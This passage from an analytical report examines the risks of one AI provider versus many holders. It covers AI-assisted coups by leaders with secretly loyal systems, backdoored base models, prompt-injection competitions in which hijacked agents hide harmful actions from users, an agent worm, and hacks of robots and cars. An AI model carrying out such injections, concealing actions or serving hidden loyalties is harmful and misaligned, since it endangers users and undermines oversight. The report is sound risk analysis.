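3. Governments and armed forces will replace many of these people with AI systems.
4. A few leaders will be able to make the systems loyal to themselves, openly or secretly, or keep the most powerful ones for their own use.
5. Those leaders can then seize power without much human support, and keep it, because strikes and disobedience no longer hurt them.

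The first step depends partly on how many AI systems a company can run at once. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. If each chip can do 2 × 10^15 calculations per second and runs at 40% of capacity, the total is about 10^23 calculations per second. Nobody knows how much computation a human brain does, and estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could therefore run between a million and 10 billion of them at once.

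The argument holds even if no single AI company is dominant, though Davidson and colleagues think a dominant company would make the risk much higher. It also holds if AI systems don't reliably do what their developers want, since a leader might still use them to seize power and then lose that power to the systems.

The third step looks weakest. A leader gains little from controlling AI systems if people still do the jobs that matter, and armed forces have strong reasons not to let one person control weapons that need no human crew. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious but argue that competition between countries could rush them. They also argue that a leader might need to control only part of the armed forces, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions when the rest didn't intervene. A leader with exclusive access to powerful hacking systems might also take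 over existing military robots.

Their other reply is that AI could help a leader stage an ordinary coup or slowly dismantle a democracy, even if people still carry the weapons. It could plan strategy, write propaganda, find gaps in the constitution and help track opponents. This is more plausible in the near term, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that AI would make a coup easier. The main obstacle would remain, because the leader would still need human supporters, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan.

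In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that the danger depended on abilities "far beyond those we see today". Since then, AI has come much closer to those abilities in hacking than in physical work. The Zero Energy results show that a model can break into a hardened network by itself, and a company's leaders decide who may use the version without safeguards. Robots that could replace soldiers on a large scale don't yet exist.

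A leader planning a coup could first try to remove any protections. Davidson and colleagues accept this but argue that one person can't remove all of them. The government could write limits into its contracts with AI companies and enforce them technically, and outside bodies could audit the models. They recommend security that holds against senior executives, rules that AI systems must not help insert secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. They also think protections might stop leaders from considering a coup, since many would try only if they saw a clear opportunity.

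These measures are worth having even if a coup is unlikely, because most of them also make it harder for anyone at an AI company to secretly tamper with its models. Outside audits and a two-person approval rule that even the chief executive can't override would have made both changes to Grok's prompt harder, whoever ordered them.

### Repairing or withdrawing a system everywhere

Central control also makes tampering much easier to undo. When users found the February change to Grok's prompt, xAI removed it for everyone, and nobody had to install anything. The malicious Paperclip skills, by contrast, could stay on users' machines after the marketplace deleted them.

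A provider can also withdraw a model from every user. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States too, including some of Anthropic's staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The government was concerned about the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and nobody had reported tampering, but a provider could turn off a tampered model in the same way.

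Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back early under a separate approval. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Most users had been without it for 19 days, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

No company or government could have done this with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies on private machines. If the model has a backdoor, some of those copies could remain dangerous for years. But an owner with a clean copy keeps it when a provider makes a mistake or a government orders a shutdown.

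## Robots and vehicles

Tampering with a robot or vehicle can injure people within seconds. A chatbot user can stop and check a suspicious answer, but someone in a car at 100 km/h, which covers 28 metres every second, may have little time to react.

Many of these machines also have to work without an internet connection. A driverless car that loses its signal in a tunnel must still drive or stop safely, so the software that steers it has to be in the car. When the maker releases a software fix, a car parked underground or a robot with a flat battery won't get it until it reconnects. An attacker who controls a machine may also be able to block its updates, and then someone has to repair it by hand.

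An attacker has two main ways to reach many machines. One is to go through the maker's servers, which communicate with all of them. The other is to take over one machine and use it to attack others nearby.

### Through the maker's servers

In March 2017, Jason Hughes gained control of Mothership, the server Tesla uses to communicate with its cars. Hughes sold parts from salvaged Teslas and reported security flaws to the company for rewards. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how he combined several small flaws to get a copy of the server's software, and then found a flaw in Mothership itself. That flaw let him pose as any car whose identification number he knew, and he got the numbers from a Tesla database. He could then see where any car was and send it commands.

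Hughes reported this to Aaron Sigel, Tesla's head of software security, who phoned him within minutes. Hughes asked for the identification number of a Tesla near Sigel in California, then moved that car from his home in North Carolina using Summon, a feature that moves an empty car a few dozen feet forwards or backwards. At the time, Tesla's cars could do little else without a driver, so he couldn't have sent them across the country. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the others within days, and paid him $50,000. Because the main flaw was on the server, the fix protected every car without owners installing anything.

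Many Teslas can now steer themselves under supervision, so the same access could be far more dangerous today. Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, told a US Senate committee that nobody can reach the driving controls from outside the car, and that nobody had ever been able to take control of a Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* points out that the second claim is false, citing Hughes and the researchers at the Chinese company Tencent who operated a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away in 2016. The driving controls may be better protected now, but Moravy's assurance is weak evidence of that because he was wrong about the past attacks.

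Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to other people's robot vacuum cleaners while trying to steer his own, a Romo made by the Chinese company DJI, with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how to do this. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's message server checked that he was a customer but not which devices were his. It therefore gave him live video, sound and floor plans from other people's homes. TechSpot reports that he could also steer their vacuum cleaners.

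TechCentral.ie's *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner controller* (2026) counts almost 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. TechSpot's figure of more than 10,000 devices may include DJI's home batteries, which used the same server. DJI closed the main gap with automatic patches on 8 and 10 February 2026, but DroneXL reported that at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February.

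Tesla and DJI could protect their whole fleets quickly because they controlled the servers, just as a provider can repair every copy of a hosted model. This only helps if someone reports the flaw before an attacker uses it, and if Hughes had been hostile, even a repair within hours might have come too late.

### From robot to robot

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It works through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the robots relied on built-in keys that Makris had already made public, so anyone within range could take complete control. Makris warned that an attacker could install a hidden program that steals data and stops the owner from updating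 the robot's firmware.

The researchers also said that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so the spread between robots was a prediction. A similar attack at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, has since made it more credible. According to OODA Loop, a team took over one robot with spoken commands and used it to infect a second robot, which was offline, over short-range wireless. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that the team controlled the second robot within minutes and made a hijacked robot hit a mannequin.

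UniPwn affected every robot with current firmware in four of Unitree's product lines, two of them humanoid, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public record of the flaw. Nobody has published a reliable count of these robots. Other researchers said Unitree had sold over 50,000 of one humanoid, the G1. That is hard to reconcile with the International Federation of Robotics' figure of about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, unless the federation doesn't count the G1 as full-size.

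Unitree responded much more slowly than Tesla or DJI. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025. In July it told them a fix might take years, and then it stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. But AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates hadn't fixed the flaw.

Unitree handled a later report better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes another way to take over a G1 by Bluetooth, which Olivier Laflamme published in August 2026. Part of the problem was on Unitree's servers, which would unlock a robot's secret key for anyone with a free account. Unitree fixed this within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his findings. The remaining flaws are in the robot's firmware, and The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version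 fixes them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). The attack can also spread from one G1 to another, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in the same room.

Some flaws can't be repaired in existing robots. The G1's radio remote control has no encryption, and Unitree says it can fix this only in its next generation of hardware, according to heise online's *39C3*. Owners of current models can protect them only by not using them where a stranger might get within radio range.

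A worm would probably spread more slowly among robots than among AI office assistants, because it needs another vulnerable robot nearby and most owners have only one. In the infection model used for AgentWorm, an outbreak dies out if infected machines come into contact with too few others. A warehouse or laboratory with dozens of the same robot would be at much greater risk. AHA! also describes how an attacker could walk a hijacked robot towards others.

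Qu, Xu and Xiao report in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service also let them take over any G1 robot that was online. For a time, an attacker could therefore have reached distant robots through the server and offline ones by radio.

### Misleading the model that directs a robot

UniPwn and the Tesla attack exploited flaws in ordinary software and would have worked even if the machines had contained no AI. An attacker can also mislead the AI model that decides what the robot does, without tampering with the software.

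Unitree's G1 robot uses a version of ChatGPT to turn spoken requests into actions. heise online reports that Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security company Darknavy used a spoken prompt injection to make the model run commands with full control of the robot's computer. The attack was so damaging because Unitree had let the model run system commands. If the model could only have chosen from a fixed list of movements, the same sentences might have made the robot walk the wrong way, but they wouldn't have given the attackers access to its camera and files.

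One staged demonstration can't show how often such attacks work. AgentWorm's success rates are for agents that handle messages and files. A robot's model also has to process speech and images affected by noise, poor lighting and people talking over one another, which could make an attack less reliable. But an attack that succeeds only once in many attempts could still hurt someone.

How completely a flaw can be repaired also depends on which part failed. Correcting a password check can fully fix a flaw in ordinary software, but retraining a model only makes a prompt injection less likely to work.

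Someone who has broken into a robot could also tamper with its AI. Laflamme says an intruder could replace the G1's image-recognition models or turn off its collision detection. The robot might then seem to work normally until a person stepped in front of it. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to injure a child badly.

A human operator may not be able to stop a hacked robot in time. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes Qu taking over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute while Qiao watched. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at Qiao, swinging its fist. An emergency stop that sends its signal through the robot's own software could fail in the same way. A switch that physically cuts power to the motors would be safer, although a humanoid without power will probably fall over.

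### Remote shut-off as protection and as weapon

A manufacturer that can stop its machines remotely can limit the damage from an attack, for instance by ordering hijacked cars to pull over. But a hostile manufacturer, or anyone who breaks into its servers, could use the same command to halt a city's transport. A shut-off mechanism built into AI chips carries the same risk of misuse.

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, isolated from outside networks. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory it could stop a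 bus or put it out of service. The bus's cameras weren't connected to the internet. The VDL bus couldn't receive remote software updates.

Electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Ruter described a theoretical risk and had no record of any safety incident, and that Yutong denied it could control the buses remotely. The choice of buses also made the test a poor comparison of Chinese and European makers. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* objects that Ruter should have compared the Yutong with a modern European bus, which would also have had some online functions.

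The Yutong bus was easy to isolate because only one link connected its critical systems to the outside world. Ruter began adding firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached a bus. ScandAsia's *Norway reviews cybersecurity after hidden remote-access feature found in Chinese buses* reports that Ruter also removed the SIM cards, which Ruter didn't mention in its own account. Removing the cards would block a remote shut-off, but it would also block remote repairs, so technicians would have to update each of the roughly 300 Yutong buses in the Oslo area in person. Ruter expects buses to become harder to isolate as they gain more driver assistance and their systems become more closely connected.

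Denmark's emergency management agency opened an investigation after the Norwegian reports. Movia, the country's largest public transport company, ran 469 Chinese-built electric buses at the time. A Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026).

In August 2026, Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) proposed changing how public bodies buy buses. Its consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), says remote access is a weakness of modern buses wherever they come from. The ministry is more worried about depending on a few suppliers from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. These countries made almost none of Norway's new buses in 2018 but 65% in 2025, according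 to magyarbusz.info's *Norway moves to curb the rise of Chinese buses* (2026). Without new measures, officials expect buses from these countries to make up about 60% of all buses by 2033.

The ministry wants county governments to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries that cooperate with Norway on security. It would also allow exceptions to the rule that new city buses must be zero-emission, but only if a suitable electric bus from one of those countries were unavailable or much more expensive. Buying Chinese diesel buses wouldn't help, because they have the same kind of online connections. The ministry admits it doesn't yet know enough to choose technical safeguards and has ordered a study.

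Norway's security service thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack Chinese vehicle brands directly. A country that disabled its own exports in peacetime would probably lose many of its foreign customers. In a war, it might care less about sales, and Norway would need its buses to evacuate civilians and move troops. The proposal is therefore mainly a precaution against a serious crisis.

### Fleet sizes and known attacks

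Most consumer robots are too small to do much physical harm, but they outsell full-size humanoids by thousands to one, even though humanoids attract much of the alarm. Cars are numerous and dangerous. Tesla's 1.74 million users of supervised self-driving can take over the driving, but this helps only if the attacker hasn't disabled the brakes or steering. There are fewer buses than cars, but about 2,400 of Norway's 12,603 buses come from countries outside its security partnerships, and losing all of these at once would disrupt transport across the country.

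None of the fleet cases described here was a proven hostile attack. Hughes, Makris and the other researchers were looking for flaws to report, and Azdoufal wanted to play with his vacuum cleaner. Electrek knows of no evidence that anyone malicious has taken remote control of a Tesla.

An earlier case involving Unitree's Go1 robot dog is harder to classify. The company said that hackers had illegally obtained the key to an outside cloud service and used it to change data and programs on customers' robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). That could describe a criminal attack or researchers testing the flaw. John Moolenaar, who chaired a US House committee on China, called the flaw intentional. Makris, who discovered it, said he couldn't tell whether Unitree's repeated flaws were deliberate or careless. Strangers can exploit either kind just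 as easily, so the danger to owners is much the same.

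## Many holders or one provider: how many systems fall together

In 2017, one flaw in Tesla's server gave an outsider access to any connected Tesla, and Tesla fixed it for every car within hours. If a hundred companies had each run 1% of those cars from their own servers, one break-in would have reached only that 1%, but attackers would have had a hundred servers to try, and some companies might have been slow to fix theirs. Whether this would have been safer depends on how secure each company was, whether they all had the same flaw, and how many cars an attacker needed to do serious harm.

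### A worked comparison

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of breaching any one group of systems, and a breach gives control of the whole group. If one provider runs every system, the attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking control of them all, so the average loss is 1% of systems a year.

If the same systems are divided equally among 100 independent holders, each with the same 1% chance of a breach each year, the chance that an attacker breaches at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The chance of losing all 100 in the same year is practically zero, and even losing ten has a chance of less than one in ten million. The average loss is still 1% of the systems a year, but it comes from frequent small losses instead of a rare total one.

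In practice, the holders wouldn't be fully independent. Suppose they all use the same flawed component, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that an attacker uses it to reach every group. (The single provider may use it too, but its 1% chance of a breach already includes attacks through that component.) Small holders are also likely to be less secure than a large provider with its own security team, so the last row of the table gives each of them a 3% chance of a breach.

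| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one group | Chance of losing every group | Average share lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 independent holders, 1% each | 63% | Practically 0 | 1% |
| 5 providers, 1% each, with a shared flaw | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 holders, 1% each, with a shared flaw | 64% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 holders, 3% each, with a shared flaw | 95% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

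Even with the shared flaw, total loss is half as likely with many holders as with one provider. But if the chance of an attack through the shared flaw rose above 1% a year, many holders would be worse than one provider in every column. Five providers give the same protection against total loss as 100 holders, with far fewer small breaches.

These figures are invented, and the provider's 1% may be too low. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, points out that common products attract more attacks because they make better targets. A provider that ran every system would be worth more effort to an attacker than any one small holder, which could offset some of the benefit of its better security.

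### How many systems an attacker needs

An attacker who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will cooperate. For harms like this, the chance of losing at least one group of systems matters most, and that chance is much higher with many holders than with one provider.

Other harms require control of most systems at once. Stopping a country's traffic, slanting the answers that a whole electorate reads, or carrying out the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe would be difficult with only 1% of the systems. In these cases having one provider is worse than having many holders, because a single breach is enough.

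Many attacks fall in between. With the shared flaw and a 1% chance of a breach at each of the 100 holders, many holders are riskier than one provider if the attacker needs four groups or fewer, and less risky if the attacker needs more. If each holder's chance is 3%, one provider becomes riskier at nine groups. So even when small holders are three times as likely to be breached, dividing the systems among them helps against any attack that needs at least 9% of the systems.

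Some kinds of harm need only one altered system. Anyone can retrain their own copy of an open-weight model, so the chance that at least one altered copy exists is close to 100%. But a private copy is useful only for harm that depends on what the model knows or can do. To get access to other people's mail, money or cars, an attacker still has to tamper with systems that those people use.

### The debate over monoculture

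Computer scientists had a similar debate about operating systems. A monoculture is a population of systems that share a component and therefore its weaknesses, like a field planted with one crop. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that Microsoft Windows had become a dangerous monoculture. They cited estimates that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002.

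Geer and colleagues distinguished two ways to prepare for failure, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means having spare systems. It works well against random faults, because if one machine in a hundred breaks down, the others can take over. It does little against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because the spares have the same flaw. Protecting against such an attack requires diversity, meaning systems of different kinds. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because almost any computer they reached was likely to have the same weakness.

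The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the paper, had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. It therefore had an interest in the conclusion, though the argument doesn't depend on who published it.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University came to a more complicated view after running a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates three kinds of attack:

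- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one secure set-up for everyone.
- **Technology attacks** exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because one error affects every machine.
- **Trust attacks** start from one breached machine and exploit the trust that others place in it. Diversity can make these easier, because an attacker has more kinds of machine to choose from and needs a flaw in only one.

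The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common but had no data to confirm this. They recommended going ahead with the monoculture and adding artificial diversity by randomly changing low-level details of each copy, such as where it stores things in memory. An attack written for one copy then usually crashes another instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination "a very sensible defense".

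The security expert Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later criticised the monoculture argument too. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he says it underestimates the drawbacks of diversity. An organisation that runs two operating systems needs expertise in both, and he considers one system set up by experts far more secure than two set up by less skilled people.

All three kinds of attack apply to AI agents. The owners who opened their copies of OpenClaw to the whole internet made a configuration mistake that a competent provider would probably have avoided. A backdoor in a popular base model would allow a technology attack on everything built from it. AgentWorm is a trust attack because it spreads when one agent persuades another.

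Artificial diversity is harder to apply to AI. It works against attacks that depend on exact details of a program, but a prompt injection is written in ordinary language, which every model has to interpret. The workshop report notes a similar limit for web standards, where randomising a program's internal details doesn't help if the attack exploits what the program is supposed to do. Protecting agents through diversity would therefore require different models, and perhaps different rules about what each agent may do.

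### The CrowdStrike failure

A faulty update in July 2024 showed how organisations that seem independent can fail together. Many large organisations run CrowdStrike's security software on their Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out an update containing an error it had failed to detect. The update affected machines that received it in the next 78 minutes and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

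Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many of those devices ran critical services. The share of systems an attacker reaches can therefore be a poor measure of harm. In the worked comparison, losing one group in a hundred would be serious if that group ran the hospitals.

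CrowdStrike distributed the update centrally but couldn't repair the damage that way. The recommended fix had to be applied by hand on each computer unless an organisation's own staff could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the update.

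This was an accident, and it only made machines crash. An attacker who controlled the same update channel might instead keep the machines running and use them, which could do more harm and would probably take longer to notice. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes escaped the fault, so updating machines at different times gives some of the protection that running different software would.

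### How few models and tools lie behind many systems

People run open-weight models on many separate machines, but most of those models come from a few developers. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face. By February 2026, 69% of newly published adaptations were based on Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. That month, people and automated systems downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, compared with 71.2 million downloads for the next eight developers combined. Six small Qwen3 models accounted for 32.9 million of the Qwen downloads.

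Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a company might download a model once and serve it to millions of people. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, use of open models is less concentrated than downloads, but DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models still handled 58% of the text between them in January 2026. Use in research is similarly concentrated. Among papers that used only one family of models, Qwen made up about half of all open-weight choices, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

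Scans of machines that run models give more direct evidence. In *Silent Brothers*, Censys and the security research group SentinelLABS report that they found 175,108 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. About 48% of the machines had a model in the same compressed format. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how such models process certain text could affect many of these machines at once, and that nobody could turn them all off centrally.

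Models in the same family don't necessarily share a flaw. Qwen3 includes 66 models, and a backdoor in one might not be in the others, or in copies that people downloaded before the tampering. The risk of many systems failing together is greatest if the tampering happens before release, or in training data that several developers share, such as Common Crawl.

The tools around the models are concentrated too. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Each could concern thousands of otherwise unconnected owners who used the same program. About a quarter involved the gateway that OpenClaw's other parts communicate through, and another quarter involved the channels that bring in messages. *After the Party* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's public collection of skills nearly doubled between March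 and July, but downloads remained highly concentrated. An attacker who took over a few popular skills could therefore reach many agents.

### Whether different models fail in the same way

Using models from several companies should help if they have different weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

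*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions about events with known outcomes, the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. But an event that surprises almost everyone produces similar errors even in forecasters who have nothing in common.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection precise. They estimate the chance that model j gets item i right as

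P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as a sign of monoculture. Allowing for differences in difficulty removed most of the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

However, their second experiment showed that this method can hide a real monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the method found almost no excess agreement. If every model in a group has the same blind spot, the formula treats the questions they all get wrong as difficult. The excess agreement reappeared when they added models from other companies. The multiple-choice results therefore can't establish how independent the models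 are.

For tampering, it matters more whether the same attack works on different models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

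The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

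An attacker who can defeat the best-protected model can therefore expect to defeat many others. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and the competitors may have refined some of them on several models. The competitors could also see the agent's earlier conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

*CounterSteer* (2026) found much less transfer when it tested attacks that people had written against other models on two open-weight models. Without warnings in the prompt, 25% of the attacks worked, and only 7% worked when the prompt included simple warnings about injected instructions. Almost all the successful attacks imitated the format that marks a new conversation turn or a tool call. Attacks that relied on disguising their text almost never transferred.

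How well diversity works depends heavily on these rates. Suppose four models each run a quarter of all agents, and an attack always works on the model it was written for. If it also works 7% of the time on the other three, it reaches 30% of agents on average. At a transfer rate of 44% it reaches 58%, and at 81% it reaches 86%. Diversity reduces the damage in each case, but when transfer rates are high, an attack still reaches far more than a quarter of the agents.

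Some attacks are much less likely to work on more than one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks written as text with attacks that feed numbers directly into a model's internal workings. The text attacks often work on other models, but the numerical ones seemingly don't, even between models of the same internal size. An outsider who can only send text therefore has the kind of attack that is more likely to work on other models.

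### How long repairs take

A flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, shows why repairs take longer when each owner has to install them. It let a malicious web page take control of a user's agent by stealing its key. According to the software company Admin By Request, OpenClaw released a fix on 29 January 2026, less than a day after receiving the report. GCVE (2026), a public record of the flaw, lists every earlier version as affected.

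On 9 February, 11 days after the fix, the security company SecurityScorecard published a scan of OpenClaw copies that were exposed to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the scan found 40,214 copies, and that 12,812 of them, about a third, could be taken over remotely. The article also says 63% were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The counts were changing as the scans continued, and the two percentages may use different definitions.

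Owners who expose their agents to the internet may also be slower to update them, so the share of unrepaired copies could be lower among all users than among exposed copies. But attacks using CVE-2026-25253 went through the owner's browser, so the flaw also affected copies that weren't exposed, and no scan can count those.

Months later, *ASTELD* (2026) cited reports of more than 500,000 exposed copies, with over 15,000 open to takeover through known flaws. That is only 3%, which might mean that owners had become better at updating, although the two counts probably used different methods. But the number of vulnerable copies had not fallen, and that number matters more than the percentage to an attacker who wants many machines.

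Some owners don't know that they need to update. Ollama released a fix for a serious flaw on 25 February 2026 but didn't say in the release notes that the update concerned security, according to NewMaxx (2026). The flaw let strangers read passwords and other people's conversations from a server's memory. Researchers described it publicly on 5 May, ten weeks after the fix, and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Automatic updates would have helped those owners, but other researchers had just found flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that could let an attacker install malicious code without the user noticing.

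A provider can usually repair a hosted model within hours. In the worked comparison, one provider loses an average of 1% of systems a year to tampering, while 100 less secure holders lose 3.5%. With a million systems, the provider would have 10,000 system-days of tampering a year if it made repairs in a day. The holders would have about a million if they took 30 days, or about 100 times as many.

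A single provider's fast repairs can begin only when someone discovers the tampering, so they help little if detection is slow. If discovery takes nine months, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the provider's average rises to 2.7 million system-days a year. Small holders might take just as long to notice, or longer.

### The arguments over open release

The best-known arguments for and against releasing advanced AI openly mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual tasks. They focus on different parts of the same calculation.

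In *Open Source AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard worries most that a small group could use AI to take control of everyone else. He regards the designers of such a system as agents of humanity who will be tempted to serve themselves unless others can see what they are doing. He therefore wants the design to be public, so that people can detect corruption and many people can search for errors. Of the four quantities, his argument relies on the share of systems that one group controls and the time it takes to find a problem.

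Hibbard accepts that malicious or incompetent people could build harmful systems from an open design, but argues that competent, well-meaning people should build better ones and use them to stop the others. He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, which governments keep secret. He argues that leaders have reasons not to use weapons that would destroy the economy they depend on, whereas using AI selfishly would make them more powerful.

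The argument about finding errors is weaker for open-weight models than for ordinary open-source software, because outsiders can't read weights like source code, though they can run white-box tests on them. The full benefit Hibbard expects would also require developers to publish their training data and methods, which few do.

In *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel concedes that any particular system might be safer with a well-chosen group than with the public. But he thinks this comparison ignores how openness affects what people build. He argues that a diverse community would produce a more robust system, while a company's commercial goals would lead it to overlook some risks. He also expects large companies to leak their secrets, because staff leave and development takes years.

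This argument depends mainly on how likely each system is to be breached or to fail. Openness creates more ways in, but it could be safer overall if it made each system much harder to subvert. Goertzel supports this by citing the quality of large open-source projects such as Linux. OpenClaw is a less encouraging example, since it's open and popular but had hundreds of security advisories in its first months. Some of them came from a coordinated audit, though, and the number of flaws people find depends partly on how hard they look.

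Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), he argues against releasing AGI because someone would soon remove the safeguards from any widely available system. He notes that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200. He thinks release would give criminals and hostile states expertise that leading countries already have, but he worries most that copies without safeguards would escape human control.

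Aguirre's argument depends on how many people can alter the system, since anyone with a copy can, and on how long a change takes to reverse, since nobody can recall the copies. It also assumes that a few bad copies are enough to cause a catastrophe. But he isn't arguing for one powerful provider. He thinks nobody should build AGI until they can keep it under control, and he warns that a closed system could leak or be stolen.

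Much of the disagreement is therefore about which harm is more likely. Hibbard fears a group that controls most of the world's AI, and having one provider increases that risk. Aguirre fears what could follow from even one uncontrolled copy, which is more likely to exist when there are many holders. Both could be right about the harm they describe. Better evidence about how often systems are breached wouldn't resolve the disagreement without evidence about how much damage one subverted system could do.

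### Whether well-behaved systems could stop subverted ones

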